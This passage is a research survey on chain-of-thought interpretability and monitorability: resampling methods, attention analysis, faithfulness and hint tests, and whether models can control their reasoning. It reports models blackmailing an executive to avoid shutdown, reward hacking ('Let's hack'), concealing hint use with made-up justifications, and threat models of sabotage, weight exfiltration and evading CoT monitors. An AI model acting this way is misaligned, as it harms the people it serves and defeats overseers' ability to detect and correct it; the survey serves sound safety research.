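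GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as recalling a fact, making a plan or doing a calculation. One category, "uncertainty management", covers expressions of doubt and backtracking. Calculations were the most common type, making up about a third of all sentences.

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after the sentence, ask for an answer each time, and compare the two. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, sentences containing calculations had the largest effect. But the method underestimates the importance of plans. A plan can determine everything that follows, but a model interrupted right after stating one hasn't carried it out yet, so its answer may be no better than before.

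They therefore let the model finish. For a sentence S, their measure works as follows:

1. Restart the model just before S 100 times. Each time, it writes some replacement sentence T and continues to an answer.
2. Restart it just after S 100 times, so that S stays in the text.
3. From the runs in step 1, keep only those in which T differs in meaning from S. An embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, makes this judgement. T counts as different if its cosine similarity to S is below 0.8, the median in their data.
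4. Compare the answers from the remaining runs with the answers from step 2.

The result is the counterfactual importance of S:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability in the first distribution and q is its probability in the second. It is zero if S doesn't change the probabilities of the answers.

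The method needs no access to the model's activations. The text determines them, so giving the model the same opening recreates its internal state. Runs that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so researchers can use each batch for both sentences.

### One trace in detail

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count.

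In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues examined, the model initially settled on 20. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of resampled runs that reached the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Interrupting the model at that point would not have revealed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet calculated anything.

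Some invented figures show how the measure works. Suppose that 80 per cent of runs that keep sentence 13 end in 19 and the rest in 20. Of 100 runs that replace it, 50 produce a sentence with a similar meaning and also reach 19 in 80 per cent of cases. The other 50 produce something different and reach 19 in only 40 per cent. The importance is then

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38

Without the filter in step 3, 60 per cent of all the replacement runs would reach 19, and the result would be only 0.10. The sentence would look unimportant partly because the model tends to write it anyway.

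Bogdan and colleagues published five real replacements for sentence 13. The two that led to the correct answer both proposed converting the number. One of the three that failed began by writing the first digit as 0110, which is a valid first step, so a reader could easily have expected it to succeed.

Across the 20 traces, sentences stating plans or uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than those stating recalled facts or calculations. The researchers call such influential sentences thought anchors. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems.

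The averages are more reliable than the scores of individual sentences. When a model is right about half the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 runs and 7 over 50 runs. Two such measurements must differ by about 17 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Sentences that contain calculations often leave far fewer usable runs, because the model writes almost the same calculation every time. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten differing replacements are unreliable.

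### Attention between sentences

For each attention head, the same team also averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated this attention on a few sentences. The same heads tended to do this across different problems, and they mostly favoured the same sentences as one another, typically plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks.

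To test whether receiver heads matter, the team switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 attention heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64 to 28 per cent when these were receiver heads, and to 37 per cent when they were other heads from the same layers. When the team switched off only 256 heads, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the evidence comes from switching off more than a quarter of the model's attention heads.

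*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) found a similar concentration as a model writes its final answer. The model's attention gradually moves towards later parts of the trace but keeps returning to a few key points.

High attention does not prove that one sentence affected another. In a third method, Bogdan and colleagues therefore blocked attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, this linked the decision in sentence 12 to recheck the answer of 20 with the discovery of a discrepancy in sentence 43, and linked both with the attempt to resolve it in sentences 65 and 66.

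The three methods agree only loosely. The effects of blocking attention had an average correlation of 0.20 with the effects from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones. But blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, and a sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

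### The price of resampling

Suppose a trace has 150 sentences and the model writes an average of 4,000 more tokens after each restart. With 100 restarts per sentence, analysing the trace takes 60 million tokens. The traces in the study were shorter, and if the new runs were about as long as the originals, each trace took around 30 million tokens.

The compute needed for resampling grows with the square of the trace's length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many places to restart from and twice as much text to regenerate from each. At about 29 tokens per sentence, as in the study, a 30,000-token trace has around 1,000 sentences, and resampling all of them would take about 1.5 billion tokens.

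Generating 60 million tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for training one GPT-4-sized dictionary on a model of GPT-3's width. But researchers can reuse a dictionary, while they have to repeat resampling for every trace. Parameter scaling increases the computation for resampling only by requiring more operations per token, while longer reasoning increases it much faster.

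*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that reduces the compute needed by not generating any text. It deletes one unit at a time, such as a sentence, runs the model over the remaining text and measures how much less probable each later unit becomes. A linear model then converts these changes into a score for every pair of units.

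| Method | What the researcher does | Tokens for a trace of 150 sentences and 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Restarts the model 100 times from each sentence | 60 million generated |
| Blocking attention | Runs the model over the trace once per sentence, hiding that sentence | 1.2 million processed |
| AttriCoT | Runs the model over the trace once per sentence, deleting that sentence | 1.2 million processed |
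| Receiver heads | Reads attention weights from one run over the trace | 8,000 processed |

Models also process existing text faster than they write new text, because they can process many existing tokens at once. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 per cent higher than the better version of the attention-blocking method. The test measured how much the probability of a unit fell after removing the earlier units that each method ranked highest. The test favours AttriCoT, which uses the same kind of removal to rank units.

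AttriCoT shows which earlier sentences made the existing text probable. Unlike resampling, it does not show what the model would have written without them, so it may report a strong dependence even if the model would have reached the same conclusion in other words.

### Removing an idea for good

Deleting a sentence does not always delete the idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar and colleagues extended resampling to handle this. If the idea reappears, they resample from that point too, and repeat until it no longer appears. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They calculate importance from only the runs in which the idea never reappears.

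Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Models in this position sometimes threaten blackmail, and their traces often include statements about the importance of their own survival. For each of four open models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and restarted the model 100 times at each sentence.

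The statements about survival were the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the outcome, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail changed it more. Ordinary counterfactual importance had not shown this difference, since it gave all types of sentence roughly equal scores.

This result is evidence against the obvious reading of these traces, that the model blackmails the executive because it has just written that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues point out that the result does not rule out such a goal being represented in the model's activations, and they do not treat it as definitive.

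They also found a problem with earlier experiments in which researchers inserted their own sentences into a trace. Inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, whether the sentences were handwritten or came from other models or other traces. Resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments with handwritten text can therefore understate a trace's influence.

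Resampling can also reveal the influence of something the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They picked 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved increasingly long portions of each to a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The longer the portion, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this influence "nudged reasoning", and distinguish it from the model making up an excuse for an answer it has already chosen.

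In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name and email address. The team restarted the model only once per sentence but used 500 traces for each version of each résumé, and grouped similar sentences across traces. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men also tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak, at 0.25. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

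### Can a reader spot the important steps?

Researchers could skip most of the resampling if important sentences were easy to recognise. Du and colleagues tested whether they are, using a simpler measure from reinforcement learning called the advantage. A step's advantage is the probability that the model reaches its original answer after writing the step, minus the probability just before it. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards or away from that answer, and it ignores shifts among other answers.

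They estimated these probabilities from 50 runs per step. Testing hundreds of steps separately would produce many false alarms, so they looked for lasting jumps in the probability over the whole trace. They called a step consequential if it very probably caused a jump of more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8 per cent of steps met this standard when Qwen3-1.7B worked through mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on.

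The wording of a reasoning step can be a poor guide to its effect. In one step of a geometry solution, the model wondered whether it had made a mistake in the problem setup, and this had no effect. In another step of the same solution, it wondered whether the mistake was in the coordinates of point A. This uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

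Language models were poor at finding such steps by reading. Even after Du and colleagues trained them for the task, only 8 to 16 per cent of their most confident choices were right when the solution was correct, though the measurements were precise enough to allow about 72 per cent. When the solution ended in a wrong answer, 55 to 60 per cent were right, perhaps partly because such solutions often introduce the wrong answer suddenly at the end, where it is easy to spot. Wei and colleagues also found that asking language models to rank the earlier steps behind each sentence worked much worse than AttriCoT.

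A step can be useful and still have a low advantage. In the earlier pencil example, a model that always writes "3 × 14 = 42" and always reaches 37 has the same chance of success before and after the multiplication, so that step's advantage is zero even if the model could not reach 37 without it. Du and colleagues accept this and argue that the measure is most informative on problems at the edge of a model's ability. It identifies the points where the trace could have gone another way, which may not be where the model does most of its computation.

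This affects one of their broader conclusions, that thinking helps mainly by ensuring that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. They base it on the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, which rose from 24 to 61 per cent with thinking on. But the probability of a correct ending at the first step already takes into account all the reasoning the model is about to do, so a model that reliably solves a problem in 300 necessary steps would produce the same result.

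*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* uses a similar measure on competition mathematics and finds that a model's chance of reaching the correct answer often falls as well as rises within a trace, because the model goes off on tangents.

### Patterns across many traces

Another approach is to look for what many traces have in common. *Global CoT analysis* generated 1,000 traces for each of several puzzles, split them into short pieces and grouped pieces with the same meaning. Each trace became a path through a network of these groups, and the networks were about 1/35 the size of the original text.

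The researchers tested whether the networks had kept useful information by using them to predict how often the model would answer correctly from a partial trace. The predictions were about as good as those of Gemini 3 Pro when it was given 20 example traces. Neither was very accurate, and the traces averaged only 316 tokens, so this is weak evidence about traces a hundred times as long.

A coarser version of the method labels the strategy in use at each point in a trace. On the same base-16 problem, the two main strategies were converting to decimal and counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. Many traces switched between them several times, often to check an answer. The reversal that Bogdan and colleagues studied in one trace was therefore part of a common pattern, at least for this problem, although most of the new traces came from another model, gpt-oss-20b.

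*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped longer traces. It defined eight types of step and 14 relations between steps, such as one step verifying or contradicting another, and used language models to label 1,260 traces from five models. QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems averaged 456 steps. Each step usually drew on only one or two earlier steps, however long the trace was.

The reasoning models' traces had similar structures, even though the models had different base models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were much more alike than the two ordinary models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, were. Findings about one reasoning model may therefore apply to others. Reasoning models also checked individual steps about 19 times per trace and complete answers about six times. Most incorrect steps played no part in the final answer, so an error in a trace is not necessarily a reason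 to distrust the result.

Hu and colleagues describe work that represented reasoning traces as trees. It found that reasoning models do better mainly because they try more varied routes to a solution, not because their individual steps are more accurate.

However, Lee and colleagues compared their maps with the effects of blocking attention to each step, and the two did not match. A step that logically follows from an earlier one in the text may not depend on it strongly inside the model, or the attention-blocking method may measure the dependence badly. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a map of the argument in the text shows how the model computes each step.

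### Traces that are hard to read

All these methods need a person or a model to judge what a sentence means, which is difficult when the trace is not in ordinary language. *The unintelligibility is ours* reports that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resemble those from OpenAI's o3, with words such as "marinade" and "illusions" where they make no obvious sense. It also cites tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour. In these tests, 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. At those rates, a trace of 30,000 tokens would contain about 165 such tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5 for GPT-5.

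Reinforcement learning is one likely cause of illegible traces, since it can reward a correct answer without rewarding readable reasoning. According to Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone led to mixed languages, and that training on worked examples first fixed the problem. But reinforcement learning alone does not always make traces illegible. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model trained this way that began to label its steps "Step 1" and "Step 2" without being told to. Based on a language model's comparison of traces on 90 AIME problems, the paper concludes that the model's traces were easier to follow than those of four other strong models.

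Such comparisons depend on how readability is defined. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have used several definitions, and that strong models' judgements may be poor evidence of whether a weaker reader can follow a trace. A trace can leave out steps that only a strong model could fill in, even when every sentence makes sense.

It is harder to establish whether the odd text helps the model reason. Language mixing is the easiest case to study, because the foreign words usually have a clear meaning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese, but in only 0.6 per cent of its answers in English. The model mixed languages slightly more in longer traces, and the researchers interpret the mixing as a strategy for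 harder problems. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser mixing had no significant effect on accuracy, but that results were worse when the switches came in bursts. Both findings could hold if difficulty causes the mixing and the mixing has little effect on accuracy.

Text that makes no sense to a reader could also help the model even if it carries no message, because each extra token gives the model another forward pass. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that irrelevant filler raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

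*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that models can answer correctly even when their traces are invalid. It describes models trained on school mathematics problems with traces that a program could check. Models whose training traces came from unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82 per cent of familiar kinds of problem correctly. Randomly shuffling a tenth of the tokens in part of each training trace also made little difference to accuracy. The conditions were deliberately artificial, and the study did not test whether the models reasoned correctly in their activations. Still, a correct answer after a garbled passage is not evidence that the passage contains a hidden argument. If a passage does contain one, researchers may have to decode it from the activations.

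### How each sentence was computed

Even with a perfectly readable trace, sentence-level methods do not explain how the model produced each sentence. In the base-16 example, the model wrote that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216. Resampling can show whether the answer depends on this line, and blocking attention can show which later sentences use it, but neither shows how the network multiplied the numbers. Similarly, the experiment shows that the sentence proposing a decimal conversion improved the model's chances, but not what in the activations led the model to recheck its first answer.

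Supporters of these methods reply that a description of every activation would not answer most questions about a long trace. *Global CoT analysis* compares this to medicine, where nobody could find the cause of a disease by studying only how atoms in tissue interact. Bogdan and colleagues similarly consider a single forward pass too small a unit for studying models that read their own output. Macar and colleagues add that a sentence can affect what a model does even if it poorly describes the model's internal state. They also expect the text and the internal computation to agree more often on complex tasks, where the model has to write down its goals and intermediate conclusions because one pass is not enough.

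This reply is convincing for questions about plans and changes of approach, which span many sentences and which resampling can test directly. It is weaker for questions about causes that never appear in the text. In the hiring experiment, resampling could show that the applicant's name changed which reasons Qwen3-8B generated, but finding out how would require looking at the activations.

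## 2025 to spring 2026: can reading the chain of thought replace looking inside?

An employer using Qwen3-8B to screen job applicants might mainly want to know whether an applicant's name made a difference, not how it changed the reasons the model gave. Many safety questions can also be answered without explaining the mechanism. For example, a developer checking whether a model cheated on a programming test often doesn't need to understand the attention heads involved. During 2025, many researchers came to think that reading the chain of thought could answer enough of these questions to make up for how little anyone understood about the activations.

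These researchers judge a trace by its monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify a stated property of a model's behaviour from the information available about the model. The observer may be a person or another language model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the text with the computation behind it, which nobody can yet read in full, whereas researchers can measure monitorability by comparing the observer's verdict with something the model did, which an experiment can often establish.

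### The case for reading the text

Researchers can read a trace without first training a dictionary or labeling latents. But people can't read millions of traces, so a language model has to do most of the reading, and that takes computation. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations to read each token, roughly a fifth of what R1 uses to write it and far more than it takes to apply Goodfire's small dictionary. But the model can connect a sentence with something written 20,000 tokens earlier, which is hard to do with a dictionary trained on short excerpts.

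The fullest statement of the case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Its main argument concerns the most severe harms. A model that sabotages a project or copies its own weights off a company's servers probably has to plan several steps ahead and avoid detection. Such planning needs working memory, a place to store intermediate results for later steps. When the chain of steps is too long for a single pass, a transformer has to use written tokens as that memory.

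Pretraining on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses, though it could in principle use its chain-of-thought tokens as a private code. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there.

They distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. A model that could subtract 5 from 42 in a single pass may still write out the subtraction because training made that a habit. The habit is useful to a reader, but different training could remove it, or the model might override it if it detected that someone was reading. Necessity is more robust because it comes from the architecture.

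The way developers train reasoning models also helps. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless. An older chat model's explanation of its steps was part of its answer, and training had rewarded answers that people liked. Korbak and colleagues give examples of reasoning models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. They could not tell in how many of these examples the model needed to write out its reasoning and in how many it did so out of habit.

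When a model needs its chain of thought to complete a task, some of its reasoning must appear there, but not necessarily the part an observer cares about. A model could write out a long calculation but decide whom the calculation should favour within a single forward pass, without writing that decision down. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks.

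### How the opportunity could disappear

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile and described four ways in which developers could lose it:

- They could scale up reinforcement learning until the text drifts away from readable language.
- They could train the chain of thought directly, for instance to be shorter or to avoid offensive content. It might then reflect less of how the model reaches its decisions.
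- They could put indirect pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning.
- They could adopt architectures that reason in vectors instead of words, which would let long chains of steps bypass the text.

The first of these weakens the hope that inference scaling will make models easier to understand, because the training that produces long chains of thought may also make them harder to read.

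Korbak and colleagues added that as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require written steps. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by October 2026 improvements in models' abilities without a chain of thought were already casting doubt on the whole approach of monitoring it.

### Two experiments from 2023

Doubts about written reasoning predate reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a subtle bias in the prompt. In one version, the correct option in the examples was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

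The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of whether the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. If the bias changes the answer but the reasoning stays about the same, the question must also affect the answer by a route that bypasses the written steps. However, a bias may change the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it.

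In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. The model had 175 billion parameters and no special reasoning training, and it usually wrote only three to six sentences. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced it with dots. If the answer stayed the same after a cut or a mistake, the model had probably reached it already.

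The effect of written reasoning on the model's answers varied widely by task. On a set of algebra problems, it raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent and changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the model already scored between 82 and 96 per cent without reasoning, and reasoning changed fewer than 10 per cent of its answers. These results fit the necessity argument, but those on a set of logic questions did not. Reasoning hardly improved accuracy there, yet the model's answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

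Dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from the extra forward passes alone. Baherwani and colleagues found that some newer models do better with irrelevant filler, so this reassurance no longer holds.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. A likely explanation is that a larger model can do more in a single pass, so it relies less on what it writes. If so, parameter scaling makes the written reasoning less informative on any given task. Inference scaling should have the opposite effect when the improvement comes from the written steps.

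### Hints that models used and did not mention

The first tests of reasoning models were encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) tested models on general knowledge questions with cues added to the prompts. When a cue influenced the answer, R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. A further experiment suggested that training with reward models, which score answers by predicted human preference, makes models less faithful. Ordinary chat models get a lot of this training.

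Later that year, Anthropic's Alignment Science team published a less favourable result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. The researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could now see the answer. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged this in its chain of thought.

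Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity can't explain the omissions.

To test whether more reasoning training would help, the team then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. At first the model mentioned hints more often, with relative gains of 63 per cent on one test and 41 per cent on another. But the rates levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent, even with much more training.

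In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do this in more than 99 per cent of cases. In most test settings, it mentioned using the hints in fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought, and often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

These experiments show that a reader can't rule out a cause just because it doesn't appear in the chain of thought. They are a weaker test of the necessity argument because, as Anthropic acknowledged, the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and a model can take in "the answer is A" in one pass.

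Some apparent omissions may also have been lucky guesses. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can get a question wrong, then get it right the second time without using the hint. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions with no hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic corrected for guessing in its later work, though METR doubts that the correction covers every case. Even if a third of Claude's cases were lucky guesses, removing them would only raise its rate of mentioning the hint from 25 to about 37 per cent.

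The test is harder to run on newer models because they tend to ignore hints. According to a system card quoted in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Claude Opus 4 used hints "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, which made Anthropic's existing tests less informative. The post argues that the method still mostly works.

### An incomplete account or a false one?

A chain of thought can leave out a cause and still describe real steps. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts, and any description in words has to leave most of it out.

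When repeated on three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought unfaithful. Replacing those chains with an ellipsis changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. Where the answer changed, the text had contributed to it even though it did not mention the hint.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question, because a model that only abbreviates its reasoning should mention the hint in some of them. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and below 50 per cent for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any model. Incompleteness therefore seems to explain the omissions well when the hint is a professor's opinion, but poorly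 for the other hints. Even where it does, someone with only one trace to read could miss a hint that the model would have mentioned in another.

METR makes a more practical version of the same reply. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a report on the model's thinking. Suppose a clue in the prompt reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7, and answers 23. The dream is made up, so the text fails a strict test of faithfulness. But the text still contains all the arithmetic that connects the clue to the answer, and a reader can easily tell that the model did not solve the original problem.

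### When the text is enough

METR tested this idea with 131 clues of varying difficulty. It gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B along with mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers that are hard to guess, so a model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing out its reasoning.

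Even with complex clues, the models did not reliably report using them. But METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, and found only three where it plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps. Another model, o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not.

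The detector did almost as well on clues that the models could understand in a single pass, catching about 99 per cent. A likely reason is that a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the text contains no real solution. METR does not attribute the result to the models being honest about the clue.

The error rates matter more when the behaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 of the thousand, and 38 of those would be false alarms. The experiment was also artificial. METR had to prompt the models strongly to use the clues. Without this prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. The runs with and without clues came from different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

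METR expected the chain of thought to be less informative about simple behaviour, such as flattery or taking an applicant's race into account. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) later found a harder case, in which the model needs its written reasoning but still doesn't mention an important influence.

In their main example, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using a patient's record. The researchers ran each case many times with a particular detail in the record, such as the patient's sex, and many times without it. If the model gives the correct diagnosis in a share p₁ of the runs with the detail and a share p₀ of those without it, then the detail made a difference in at least this fraction of the correct answers:

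R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the detail and 40 per cent without it, R is 0.2, so the model should mention the detail's influence in at least a fifth of its correct runs. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

In these cases, sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never wrote that either had affected its reasoning. It often copied such details from the record, but the researchers counted a mention only if the trace used the detail in an argument.

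Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned about the laboratory values in writing and added the effect of the patient's sex only at the last moment, inside one pass. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail and inserted the detail only where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. So most of the influence must have worked through the written reasoning, by changing what the model wrote without appearing there as a reason. Macar and colleagues found a similar gradual influence from unmentioned hints.

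The result is compatible with METR's. To use a complex clue, a model has to spend many consecutive tokens working it out, and those tokens show what it is doing. A patient's sex, however, can influence many small judgements without the model ever discussing it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that text becomes reliable when a model has to devote enough consecutive passes to whatever an observer is looking for, but they have not tested this. Their experiments covered harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters.

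On this evidence, the chain of thought is best at showing lengthy steps that a model had to carry out, such as decoding a clue or planning how to cheat a test. It is much worse at showing why a model preferred one option when a small bias was enough to decide the choice. For example, reading one medical trace would not reveal the effect of the patient's sex, but comparing thousands of runs would reveal it without access to activations.

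A reader can also misjudge text that contains all the information needed to judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model look for security flaws in computer code. Three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the right answer, then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched human labels 42 per cent of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. Across the three models tested, the majority verdict was "incorrect" for only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

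In one case, the model claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The flaw was in plain view, but all three graders accepted the claim. Li and colleagues also had some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. When they removed a direction in the activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This shows that a reader's failure to spot a flaw is not evidence that the text is unfaithful, though it is far from proof that the reasoning was faithful.

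### Can models control what their reasoning shows?

Most of these failures were omissions, with no sign that a model was trying to hide anything. If a model could deliberately shape its reasoning for a reader, even complicated plans might not appear in the text. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI, New York University, University College London and the University of Pennsylvania published a study of whether current models can do this.

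Testing this directly is hard because researchers can't easily get a model to try its best to deceive them. Instead, the study openly told models how to write their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes three types of instruction: leave something out, add something, or change the style. A model might have to avoid a certain word, number its sentences or write in capitals while solving an ordinary problem. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that the CoT-Control test set contains over 14,000 tasks based on existing benchmarks.

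The models could easily follow such instructions in their final answers but mostly failed to do so in their reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which The Decoder cites, reported a success rate of 0.3 per cent for reasoning 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 0.2 per cent.

The researchers found this reassuring because reading the chain of thought helps against deliberate concealment only if models can't reshape it at will. A model that can't keep a particular word out of its reasoning when asked would probably struggle to keep out all traces of a plan. The result also supports part of Korbak and colleagues' case, since a model's tendency to think out loud is more useful to an observer if the model has difficulty suppressing it.

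But following instructions is only a proxy for concealment. Writing in capitals takes a different skill from giving a misleading account of a plan, and Van Deventer and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested how control over reasoning relates to monitorability. They also cite the study's finding that control increases with model size, so parameter scaling could make the text less useful in this way too. A model with a low control score could still produce omissions like those in the medical experiment, because it can fail to mention an influence without having any control over its reasoning.

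### Substitute or complement?

Some researchers were already treating the chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them presented it this way. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and in work on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27). Barez and colleagues object that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". In one experiment they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations showed that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other features for the addition, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach.

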